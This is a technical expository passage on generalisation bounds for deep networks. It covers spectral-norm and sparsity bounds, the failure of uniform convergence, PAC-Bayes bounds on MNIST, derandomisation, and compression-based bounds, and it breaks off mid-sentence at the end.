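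The product of spectral norms is pessimistic because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether an average over the data could replace this worst case. They also prove that the Rademacher complexity of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ is at least proportional to $r$, which seems to make the product unavoidable. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) argues that such lower bounds reflect the scale of a network's outputs more than the complexity of the class. The lower bounds also do not settle what happens when the loss has a finite range, as the 0–1 loss does.

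Dividing by the margin is essential. Doubling the weights of a ReLU network's last layer doubles its outputs and margins but changes no prediction. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, if a bound ignored the weights, rescaling a network in this way would shrink the penalty. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the product of norms doubles along with the margins, so rescaling does not lower the bound.

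Dividing by the margin also makes the measure more stable during training. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not. Margins normalised by $\mathcal C(A)$ were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, so the measure distinguishes the two cases, which VC dimension cannot do. It is less reliable for comparing datasets. By this measure, CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although the network did learn something from CIFAR-100. Bartlett and colleagues used their bound for comparisons like these instead of computing a certificate.

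### Numerical values on real networks

The computed values of these bounds are very large. Dziugaite and Roy tried a Rademacher bound based on the path norm, which contains a factor of $2^L$, on a network with one hidden layer. The usual random initialisation already gave a vacuous bound, so they shrank the initial weights by a factor of 400. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error fell noticeably below chance. Penalising the path norm helped only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at 20% to 30%.

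Bazinet and colleagues used a more recent norm-based bound, by Galanti and colleagues (2023), as a baseline for their own method. Their method gave bounds far below 100%.

| Network | Dataset | Test error | Norm-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 0.50% | about $3\times10^{8}$% |
| ResNet18 (18 layers) | CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | about $4\times10^{21}$% |

Galanti and colleagues designed their bound for networks in which each unit has few inputs. According to Nong and Ledent, it contains a factor of $k^L$, where $k$ is the largest number of active connections into any unit, so the bound grows exponentially with the depth $L$ even if the norms contribute nothing. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the size of the norms to cross-entropy training, in which larger weights continue to reduce the loss after the network has classified every training example correctly.

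More data would not realistically help. Even if the bound shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ with the norms held fixed, bringing the CIFAR-10 value down to 100% would take about $10^{39}$ times as many images. The norms also grow with the sample size. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, stopping when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the penalty in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, quadrupling the data cuts the test error by about 45% and multiplies the penalty by at least 2.6.

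Those networks updated their weights after every example. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they do not always grow with the sample size. But a bound that gets worse with more data cannot explain why more data helps, and one of Nagarajan and Kolter's criteria for a satisfactory bound is that it shrinks as the sample size grows.

### A classifier that defeats two-sided uniform convergence

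Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better norm could solve the problem. The VC, Rademacher and spectral-norm bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the error on the sample is close to the risk for every classifier in some class at once. The proofs are usually two-sided, meaning they limit the difference in both directions. A smaller class gives a smaller bound, and the smallest bound comes from discarding a fraction $\delta$ of the possible training samples and keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm would produce from the rest. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem where even this bound is nearly vacuous.

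Each input in their problem has a signal part $s$ and a noise part $z$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the signal is $s=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise has $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32, and it carries no information about the label. The classifier answers with the sign of $a\cdot s+b\cdot z$. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent gives

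$$a=2nu,\qquad b=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i .$$

The output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the classifier is correct. On a fresh example, the signal contributes $4n\|u\|^2=4$ to this product, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D=1{,}000n$, this standard deviation is about 1 and the classifier errs less than 0.01% of the time. On a training example, the noise vector $z_i$ is one of the terms in $b$, which adds about 32 and makes the total about 36.

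If we replace the noise $z_i$ with $-z_i$ in every training example and keep the signal and the label, the contribution of 32 changes sign, the total becomes about $-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

For $\delta\le1/4$, Nagarajan and Kolter show that no matter which fraction $\delta$ of the samples is discarded, some remaining classifier has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ but misclassifies every point in a remaining sample. The best two-sided uniform convergence bound is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$, even though every classifier it has to cover may have a test error below $\varepsilon$.

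They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives another sample from the same distribution. The trained network misclassified every point in this new sample, even though its test error fell as the training set grew. Here the misclassification was observed experimentally rather than proved.

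In the construction, the classifier's error on the reversed sample is higher than its risk, whereas a generalisation bound only needs to rule out a risk much higher than the training error. A purely one-sided argument could therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds, despite their one-sided form, are also nearly vacuous in this example. The held-out bound avoids this problem because it concerns a single classifier. The theorem does not cover training with explicit regularisation, and it does not establish that networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 behave like the constructed classifier.

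### Applying uniform convergence to a related predictor

If the noise weights $b$ cause the failure, one could set $b=0$ and analyse the resulting classifier, which has very few weights, a small test error and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this but object that the bound then applies to a different classifier, and that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original one.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose carrying it over by other means. They compare the learned predictor $h$ with a surrogate $Q$, a related predictor that is easier to bound, and split the expected generalisation gap into three parts:

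$$\mathbb E[R(h)-\hat R(h)]=\mathbb E[R(h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(h)].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term, the surrogate's own gap. The other two terms, the difference between the predictors' risks and the difference between their training errors, need separate arguments. A good surrogate may make more training errors than $h$ but have a much smaller gap.

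Their main example is linear regression with more features than observations, where the learned predictor fits the noisy training labels exactly. They prove that uniform convergence fails for any class that contains this predictor with probability above 2/3. Their surrogate is the predictor the same method would have learned from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under conditions on the features that other researchers had already identified as sufficient for good predictions. In a second example, modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the learned classifier restores uniform convergence.

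This defence is narrower than the title suggests. Both sides agree that uniform convergence fails when applied directly to the learned predictor, and Negrea and colleagues describe their method as separating the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part that it does not. The method also does not immediately give certificates, because the decomposition concerns an average over training samples and nobody can compute the noise-free surrogate without knowing the true labels.

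### Pointwise and sparsity-based bounds from 2026

Two papers from 2026 replace the crude measures of size with finer ones. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every trained network its own complexity instead of one value for a whole class. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound for fully connected networks is

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(w_l+w_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}},$$

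where $w_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_{l-1}$ is the effective rank of the previous layer's outputs: roughly, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably across the training images. A parameter count would have $w_l w_{l-1}$ in place of each term. The saving is large when a wide layer uses few directions. In an MNIST network with seven layers of 4,096 units, the effective ranks of those layers' outputs were between 12 and 59.

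This complexity can fall as networks grow. When Li and Xu widened those seven layers from 64 to 4,096 units, the complexity fell from 64 million to 48 million, even though the number of weights rose from 6 million to 115 million and the VC measure rose more than twentyfold. On CIFAR-10, the complexity was 8.8 million for a 20-layer ResNet and 2.6 million for a 110-layer ResNet. The 110-layer network also had the smaller generalisation gap.

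Li and Xu tabulate these complexities without converting them into error bounds. Dividing them by the number of training images and taking the square root gives about 28 to 33 on MNIST and 7 to 14 on CIFAR-10. Even the smallest of these values corresponds to a bound of about 700%, before constants are included. The measured generalisation gaps were about 2 percentage points on MNIST and 6 to 8 on CIFAR-10. The complexity also exceeded the number of weights in every case except the widest MNIST network.

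The version of the theorem that uses only the training sample also assumes, without proof, that the directions visible in the sample adequately represent those in the whole distribution. Making a bound pointwise is not enough to avoid Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, which also covers two-sided bounds with a different value for each classifier.

Nong and Ledent exploit the fact that many trained weights are zero or nearly zero. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, whose norms they limit. If the small entries are exactly zero, the main term of the bound is

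$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|A_l\|_0}\right),$$

where $\|A_l\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights in layer $l$. This improves on earlier parameter-counting bounds, which charge for every weight, and avoids the product of spectral norms. It is still demanding. For an eight-layer network and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this term falls below 1 only if fewer than about 6,000 weights are non-zero, even without the hidden constants and logarithms.

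In experiments with eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights, the new bounds were much smaller than a parameter-counting bound. The comparison left out logarithmic terms, so the plotted values are not guaranteed bounds. Nong and Ledent concede that for large, deep networks "the bounds remain vacuous at realistic scale". They add that all bounds based on uniform convergence share this limitation unless they use a data-dependent prior, one trained on part of the data. This claim is too broad if it covers modified networks, because without such a prior, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous MNIST bound for a compressed network, and Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for a network whose weights vary randomly from one prediction to the next.

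## How did PAC-Bayes bounds first fall below one?

A union bound includes a penalty for specifying the exact weights that training produces, even though a network usually makes nearly the same predictions after a small change to those weights. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid much of this penalty by bounding the average risk of many similar networks instead of the risk of one. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, presented them as an alternative to the VC dimension. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used one to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls this result a milestone.

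### The theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound uses two probability distributions over classifiers. Whoever computes the bound must fix the prior $P$ without using the data in the bound, but may choose the posterior $Q$ after seeing them, by any method. Let $R(Q)$ be the average risk of classifiers drawn at random from $Q$, and $\hat R(Q)$ their average training error. In the version by Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

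$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the same relative entropy between two coins as in the held-out bound, so the binary KL inverse turns the inequality into an upper limit on $R(Q)$. On the right, the new term is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

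which is zero if $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on classifiers that were improbable under $P$. Maurer interprets it as the information gained in going from prior to posterior. The other term is small, about 9 nats for 55,000 examples at 95% confidence.

The words "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem doesn't require the prior $P$ to be a correct belief or the posterior $Q$ to follow from it by Bayes' rule. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound is larger but still holds.

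The proof also shows why $Q$ may depend on the data. For one fixed classifier $h$, Maurer proves that the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}$ over random samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, this limit also holds after averaging over classifiers drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right]\le\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

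A general inequality then allows a switch from $P$ to any other distribution. For every function $f$ and every $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\left[e^{f(h)}\right].$$

Setting $f(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$ gives an upper bound on the average of the individual relative entropies under $Q$. Because kl is convex, this average is at least the relative entropy between the averages $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$, and dividing by $n$ gives the theorem. The proof needs no union bound over posteriors because its only probabilistic step bounds an average over $P$, which is the same for every $Q$.

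If $Q$ puts all its probability on one classifier $h$ from a finite list, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln(1/P(h))$. As Langford points out, this is the complexity term of the Occam's razor bound, so in this case PAC-Bayes doesn't improve on that bound. With real-valued weights and a continuous prior, any single setting of the weights has prior probability zero, so the posterior has to be spread out to keep the KL divergence finite.

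### Why noise lowers the cost

Suppose the posterior $Q$ is the prior $P$ restricted to a region of weight space with prior probability $v$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln(1/v)$, which shrinks as $v$ grows. If a million equally probable weight settings all classify the training images well, the KL divergence is $\ln(10^6)\approx13.8$ nats smaller for a posterior spread evenly over all of them than for a posterior on any one of them.

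For neural networks, researchers usually choose Gaussian distributions, because the KL divergence then has a simple formula. Let the prior give weight $i$ a mean of $w_{0,i}$ and a variance of $\lambda$, and let the posterior give it a mean of $w_i$ and a variance of $s_i$, with all weights independent. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\lambda}+\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right].$$

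The first term grows as a weight's mean moves away from its prior mean, and the remaining terms together grow as its variance moves away from the prior's. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and variance adds nothing to the total. Many weights in a network trained on MNIST can do this, because the corner pixels are blank in every image and any amount of noise in the weights attached to them is harmless.

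The more precisely the posterior specifies the weights, the larger its KL divergence from the prior. If the posterior standard deviation of a weight is 1% of the prior's, the variance terms alone add 4.1 nats. In a network with 471,000 weights, this adds up to about 1.9 million nats, far too many for a non-vacuous bound with 55,000 examples. More noise in the weights reduces the divergence but causes more training errors, so the best posterior is a compromise between the two. This compromise works well if the trained network lies in a "flat" region, where large changes to the weights hardly affect the training error.

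Dziugaite and Roy trace this trade-off to 1993 work by Hinton and van Camp, who trained networks with four hidden units by minimising the squared error plus the KL divergence. Hinton and van Camp thought of the KL divergence as the length of a message describing the weights, and did not compute error bounds.

### Networks with two hidden units

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for trained neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. The title is a joke about the method, which bounds the true error of a distribution over networks built around the trained network, rather than the true error of the trained network itself.

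Their networks had two hidden units. After training a network, they found, for each weight, the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a fixed target of 1 or 5 percentage points while the other weights stayed fixed. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy by more than the target, so they scaled all the variances down by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched it. The resulting Gaussian was the posterior, and the prior was a Gaussian centred at zero.

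Langford and Caruana tested the method on 100 examples of an artificial problem, in which only one of 25 inputs was related to the label, and on 200 examples from Adult, a collection of census records. On the artificial problem, the best available bound for the ordinary network rose above 10,000%. The bounds for the stochastic network, whose weights are noisy, were two to three orders of magnitude lower and non-vacuous. This comparison is approximate, because the older theorem left a constant unspecified and they had to guess it. They acknowledge that it is also slightly unfair, because a bound in KL form can never exceed 100%, so they also plotted the complexity term on its own. It stayed well below the number of examples.

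The noise made the stochastic network only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one; on Adult, its true error was typically half a percentage point higher. The bound was also a rough guide to when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the artificial problem and 18,000 on Adult.

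The method does not work for large networks. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, changing one weight rarely affects the training error, so testing weights one at a time cannot show how much noise the network can tolerate in all of them at once.

### Dziugaite and Roy's procedure

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search over single weights with gradient descent on the bound. Since the theorem holds for every posterior at once, they could use the same 55,000 MNIST images to train the network, optimise the posterior and compute the bound. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

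1. They trained an ordinary network for 20 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

2. They centred the prior at the network's random initial weights $w_0$, with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight. This is legitimate because the initial weights do not depend on the images.

3. They started the posterior at the trained weights and took 200,000 gradient steps, adjusting the mean and variance of every weight, along with $\lambda$, to minimise

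$$\text{surrogate loss}+\sqrt{\tfrac12 B},\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2\ln\left(100\ln\frac{0.1}{\lambda}\right)+\ln\frac{\pi^2n}{6\delta}}{n-1}.$$

4. They paid for choosing $\lambda$ after seeing the data. The theorem requires a fixed prior, so they applied it to a whole series of priors with variances $\lambda_j=0.1\,e^{-j/100}$, and gave the $j$-th prior a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities sum to $\delta$. After the optimisation, they rounded $\lambda$ to a value in the series.

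5. They estimated the stochastic network's training error from 150,000 random draws of the weights. Computing the exact average over all possible weights is infeasible, so they used a binary KL inverse to get an upper limit on it from the draws.

6. They put this upper limit and $B$ into another binary KL inverse, which gave the bound on the risk.

Step 3 uses two approximations so that gradient descent can minimise the bound. It replaces the error rate, which does not change smoothly with the weights, with a rescaled logistic loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. It also replaces the KL inverse with the square root, because the KL inverse is almost flat when the complexity is large, and its gradient is then of little use to the optimiser. The final bound is still valid because step 6 computes it with the actual error rate and the KL inverse.

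Step 4 adds very little to the bound. At the starting value $\lambda=e^{-6}$, the terms in the numerator of $B$ other than the KL divergence total about 27 nats, about 12 of which come from the choice of $\lambda$. The bound holds with probability 96.5%, because the theorem allows a 2.5% chance of failure and the estimate from random draws adds another 1%.

### Results on two-class MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy applied the procedure to six networks of different sizes.

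| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Training error, stochastic network | Test error, stochastic network | KL divergence (nats) | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
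| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |

For the network with one layer of 600 units, the complexity is $B\approx(5{,}144+27)/54{,}999\approx0.094$. The bound is the error rate $p$ at which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,p)$ reaches this value:

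$$0.028\ln\frac{0.028}{0.161}+0.972\ln\frac{0.972}{0.839}\approx0.094,$$

so $p=0.161$. The square-root formula would have given $0.028+\sqrt{0.094/2}\approx0.245$. The KL inverse thus accounts for more than eight percentage points of the improvement, with no change to the network or the posterior.

Counting the possible settings of the same weights as 32-bit numbers gave a complexity term of 10.4 million nats, about 2,000 times the KL divergence here. The KL divergence averages only 0.011 nats per weight. By the Gaussian formula, a weight contributes at least 0.32 nats if its posterior standard deviation is at most half the prior's, so at most about 16,000 of the 471,000 weights can be that precise. Nearly all the weights are about as noisy under the posterior as under the prior, or noisier, and the network still classifies 97% of the training images correctly.

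The PAC-Bayes bounds are still several times the test error. Dziugaite and Roy estimate that bounds computed from held-out data would be around 3%. For the stochastic 600-unit network, the binary KL inverse gives a bound of about 3.9% with 10,000 test images and the same 96.5% confidence, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 16.1% from the training data. Lowering the PAC-Bayes bound to 5% at the same training error would require reducing the KL divergence from 5,144 to about 300. Later researchers achieved such reductions mainly by training the prior on part of the data.

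Dziugaite and Roy emphasise that the bounds grow slowly with network size. The largest network has about five times as many weights as the 600-unit network, but its KL divergence is only 66% higher. But the bounds do not predict which network is best. The 600-unit network has the lowest bound but is tied for the highest ordinary test error. The three-layer network has the lowest test error and the second-highest bound.

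### Random labels

The same procedure produced the vacuous bound of 135.2% for random labels. SGD took 120 passes through the data to fit these labels almost perfectly. The optimised posterior had a KL divergence of 201,131 nats, 39 times that for the true labels, which made the square-root complexity term 1.352.

The bound could have been much smaller than 135.2%. If the posterior had returned all the way to the prior, the KL divergence would have been zero and the training error about 50%, giving a bound of about 52%, just above chance. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%, but it stopped at 11.2%. The bound was therefore large partly because the optimiser did not find the best posterior. A poor optimiser makes the bound larger but cannot make it invalid, whatever the labels.

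### Which parts of the procedure mattered?

Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, tested the ingredients separately on MNIST with ten, five and two classes, using networks with two hidden layers of 300 units. Unlike Dziugaite and Roy, Pitas kept the posterior means at the trained weights. Moving the centre of the prior from zero to the random initialisation was the main change that made the bounds non-vacuous. Optimising a separate variance for each weight then improved the bounds little or not at all over using one variance for all weights.

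Dziugaite and Roy had also found that centring the prior at the initialisation worked much better than centring it at zero, which they explain by the network's symmetries. Reordering the hidden units, together with their weights, does not change any prediction. A layer of 600 units has $600!$ orderings, and a prior centred at zero treats them all alike, so it can add up to $\ln(600!)\approx3{,}240$ nats to the KL term for specifying an ordering that makes no difference. Random initialisation already favours one ordering, and SGD probably does not undo this.

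The posterior does need a flat region, one that tolerates noise, but on MNIST, using gradient descent to fit a separate noise variance for each weight worked little better than using one variance for all of them. This may be partly because the optimiser did not converge. When Pitas instead calculated the variances from a quadratic approximation to the loss, the MNIST bounds improved by 5–10%, though they remained far from tight. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous, even after Pitas merged the ten classes into two. Pitas blames the assumption that the noise in different weights is independent, and reports modest improvements on MNIST from allowing correlations among the weights that feed the same unit.

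### Stochastic and ordinary networks

The bound of 16.1% applies to a stochastic network, which draws new weights from the posterior for every prediction and so may give the same image different labels. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give breast cancer diagnosis as an example of a use where this would be unacceptable. One alternative is to draw the weights once and keep them. The expected risk over that draw is again at most 16.1%, but an unlucky draw could be much worse. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the risk is below 32.2% with probability at least one half.

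SGD produced a single fixed network, and a Gaussian posterior gives any single weight setting a probability of zero. This network could therefore have a risk of 100% without changing the average risk that the theorem bounds. Its measured test error of 1.8% shows that it is better than the stochastic network, but the theorem does not imply this.

Dziugaite and Roy checked that the SGD solution lies near the posterior they optimised. Measured in the posterior's own standard deviations, it was closer to the centre than all 10,000 random draws. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Pitas notes, nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from its centre. With 471,000 weights, the shell's radius is about 686 standard deviations. The SGD solution lies between the centre and the shell, in a region with almost no posterior probability, so networks there contribute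 almost nothing to the average error that the theorem bounds.

Leblanc and Germain give an exact relation between the two kinds of risk. For a particular classifier $h$, let $a$ be the average error rate of draws from $Q$ on the inputs that $h$ classifies correctly, and $b$ their average error rate on the inputs that $h$ gets wrong. If $a\ne b$, then

$$R(h)=\frac{R(Q)-a}{b-a}.$$

A small $R(Q)$ is therefore informative about $h$ only if the draws tend to be wrong where $h$ is wrong. A majority vote over the draws guarantees this. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the draws are wrong, so $b\ge1/2$, and since $a\ge0$, the vote's risk is at most $2R(Q)$. Leblanc and Germain credit this "factor-2" bound to Langford and Shawe-Taylor's *PAC-Bayes & Margins*. It limits the risk of a vote over the 600-unit posterior to 32.2%. For a linear classifier with symmetric Gaussian noise, the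 vote agrees with the classifier at the centre, so the bound covers that classifier too. This argument does not extend to networks with hidden layers, where the vote and the central network can disagree.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, identify the extra term needed to bound the network at the posterior mean $\bar w$:

$$\left[R(\bar w)-R(Q)\right]-\left[\hat R(\bar w)-\hat R(Q)\right].$$

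The first bracket is the change in risk from removing the noise, and the second is the change in training error. If the loss were a convex function of the weights, removing the noise could never increase the risk, but neural network losses are not convex. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the extra term for smooth losses, which do not include the 0–1 loss.

For the 600-unit network, the measured errors give a rough value for this term if the SGD solution stands in for the posterior mean. Removing the noise lowers the test error from 3.4% to 1.8% and the training error from 2.8% to 0.1%, and the difference between these reductions puts the term at about 1.1 percentage points. This estimate requires a test set, which would also directly give a held-out bound of about 2.3% for the ordinary network.

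## How does compressing a network yield a bound, and how tight is it?

A compression bound can cover a single network with fixed weights if the network has a short description, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise covers a stochastic network. The proof again uses the weighted union bound, with the weights in the union bound taken from a code for describing networks.

### From a code to a bound

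Choose a code, before looking at the training data, that assigns a string of bits to every network it can describe. Let it be a prefix code, in which no string is the beginning of another, so a decoder always knows where a description ends. If network $h$ takes $b(h)$ bits, a long run of fair coin tosses begins with the string for $h$ with probability $2^{-b(h)}$. No run can begin with the strings of two different networks, so these probabilities sum to at most 1:

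$$\sum_h 2^{-b(h)}\le 1.$$

The weights $P(h)=2^{-b(h)}$ are therefore a legitimate prior, one that favours short descriptions. With these weights, the union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{b(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The complexity term $b(h)\ln 2$ can also go into the binary KL inverse, which is tighter.

Ordinary compressed files do not form a prefix code, but recording the length of each file fixes this and takes few extra bits. Zhou and colleagues assume that no description is longer than $2^{72}$ bits and use 72 bits to state its length. In their 2022 paper on image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues use about $2\log_2 b$ bits for a description of $b$ bits, which is 23 bits when the description is 3,000 bits long. They also count the bits needed to record tuning choices, so choosing the best of eight combinations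 of settings adds 3 bits.

The theorem holds for any method of finding the short description. If compression damages the network, its training error rises, but the bound computed with that higher error is still valid. The bound applies to the decompressed network, not the original.

### How short does the description have to be?

At 95% confidence, the $\ln(1/\delta)$ term is equivalent to only about 4 bits of description, so the penalty is very nearly $\sqrt{b\ln 2/(2n)}$. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the penalty reaches 1 at $b=100{,}000/\ln 2\approx144{,}000$ bits, or 18 kB. A penalty of 0.1 requires a description a hundred times shorter, about 1,440 bits or 180 bytes. If each weight is stored as a 32-bit number, 18 kB holds about 4,500 weights and 180 bytes holds 45.

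If the network makes no training errors, the binary KL inverse gives $1-2^{-b/n}$, which is considerably lower.

| Description length | Square-root form | Binary KL inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 144,000 bits (18 kB) | 100% | 86% |
| 14,400 bits (1.8 kB) | 32% | 18% |
| 1,440 bits (180 bytes) | 10% | 2% |

The expression $1-2^{-b/n}$ equals the chance-level error for $K$ classes, $1-1/K$, exactly when $b=n\log_2K$. This is the number of bits needed to list the training labels, about 166,000 for CIFAR-10. So a network that fits every training label gets a bound below chance only if its description is shorter than the list of labels.

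Random labels are almost impossible to compress substantially. There are $2^m$ strings of $m$ bits but fewer than $2^{m-c+1}$ descriptions of at most $m-c$ bits, so at most a fraction $2^{1-c}$ of the strings can be shortened by $c$ bits or more. Lotfi and colleagues use this counting argument to show that networks that fit random labels have no short descriptions. The real CIFAR-10 labels can be compressed from 20.3 KiB, when listed directly, to 8.6 KiB, when encoded as a network plus the information needed to correct its mistakes.

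Zhou and colleagues saw the effect in a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Every version could lose half its weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. When more weights were removed, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random.

### Pruning, quantisation and credit for noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues linked compression to generalisation in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018). They measured how well a network tolerates noise, showed that a noise-tolerant network can be replaced by a simpler network that is nearly equivalent, and bounded the simpler network's error. Zhou and colleagues list the resulting bounds as vacuous on MNIST and ImageNet. They instead ran existing compression methods on a network and measured the size of the result.

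The network for MNIST was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights. Pruning set all but 1.5% of these to zero, leaving about 6,500. Quantisation then replaced each surviving weight with one of 16 values from a codebook for its layer, so each takes 4 bits. The complete description came to 8.1 KiB. The 4-bit entries account for only about 3.2 KiB of this, so most of the description must record where the surviving weights are.

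Zhou and colleagues then reduced the effective length by using the network's tolerance to noise. They added Gaussian noise to each surviving weight, with a standard deviation of 5% of the range of weights in its filter, which hardly affected accuracy. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each network the code can describe. If two codebook values are close relative to the noise, both contribute to the prior probability of the noisy weight, so the bound no longer includes all the bits needed to choose between them. This saves at most the 4 bits used to encode the choice.

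This credit reduced the effective size from 8.1 to 6.23 KiB and gave a bound of 46%. If there were no training errors, the binary KL inverse would give 54% for the larger size and 45% for the smaller, so nearly all of the 46% comes from the description length. The drawback of the credit is that the bound again covers a stochastic network.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues first used SqueezeNet, an existing network that compresses to 0.47 MiB. The plain compression bound on its error was 98.6%, below the 99.9% error of random guessing. They got a tighter bound with a version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones. Pruning two thirds of its weights and quantising the rest shrank it from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB, and the noise credit reduced the size counted in the bound by another 102 KiB. The noise raised the training error from 33% to 35%. The bound, calculated with the binary KL inverse,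 is 96.5% with the noise and would have been about 98.0% without it.

The effective size of 350 KiB equals 2.2 bits per training image. Zhou and colleagues' target of 30 KiB, at 90% training accuracy, would equal 0.19 bits per image.

### Training in a random subspace

Recording the positions of surviving weights is expensive, and Lotfi and colleagues avoid it by making the network compressible from the start. They write its $D$ weights as

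$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random initialisation, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a vector of only $d$ numbers. Training changes $w$ and nothing else. The decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed, so the description needs to contain only $w$. A dense matrix $P$ would be far too slow for a large network, and Lotfi and colleagues build it from much smaller random matrices instead.

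They then restrict the entries of $w$ to a few values, typically 7 or 11, and train these values together with the entries themselves. Arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values than on rare ones, turns the result into a file. With $L$ values that occur with frequencies $p_k$, the length is at most

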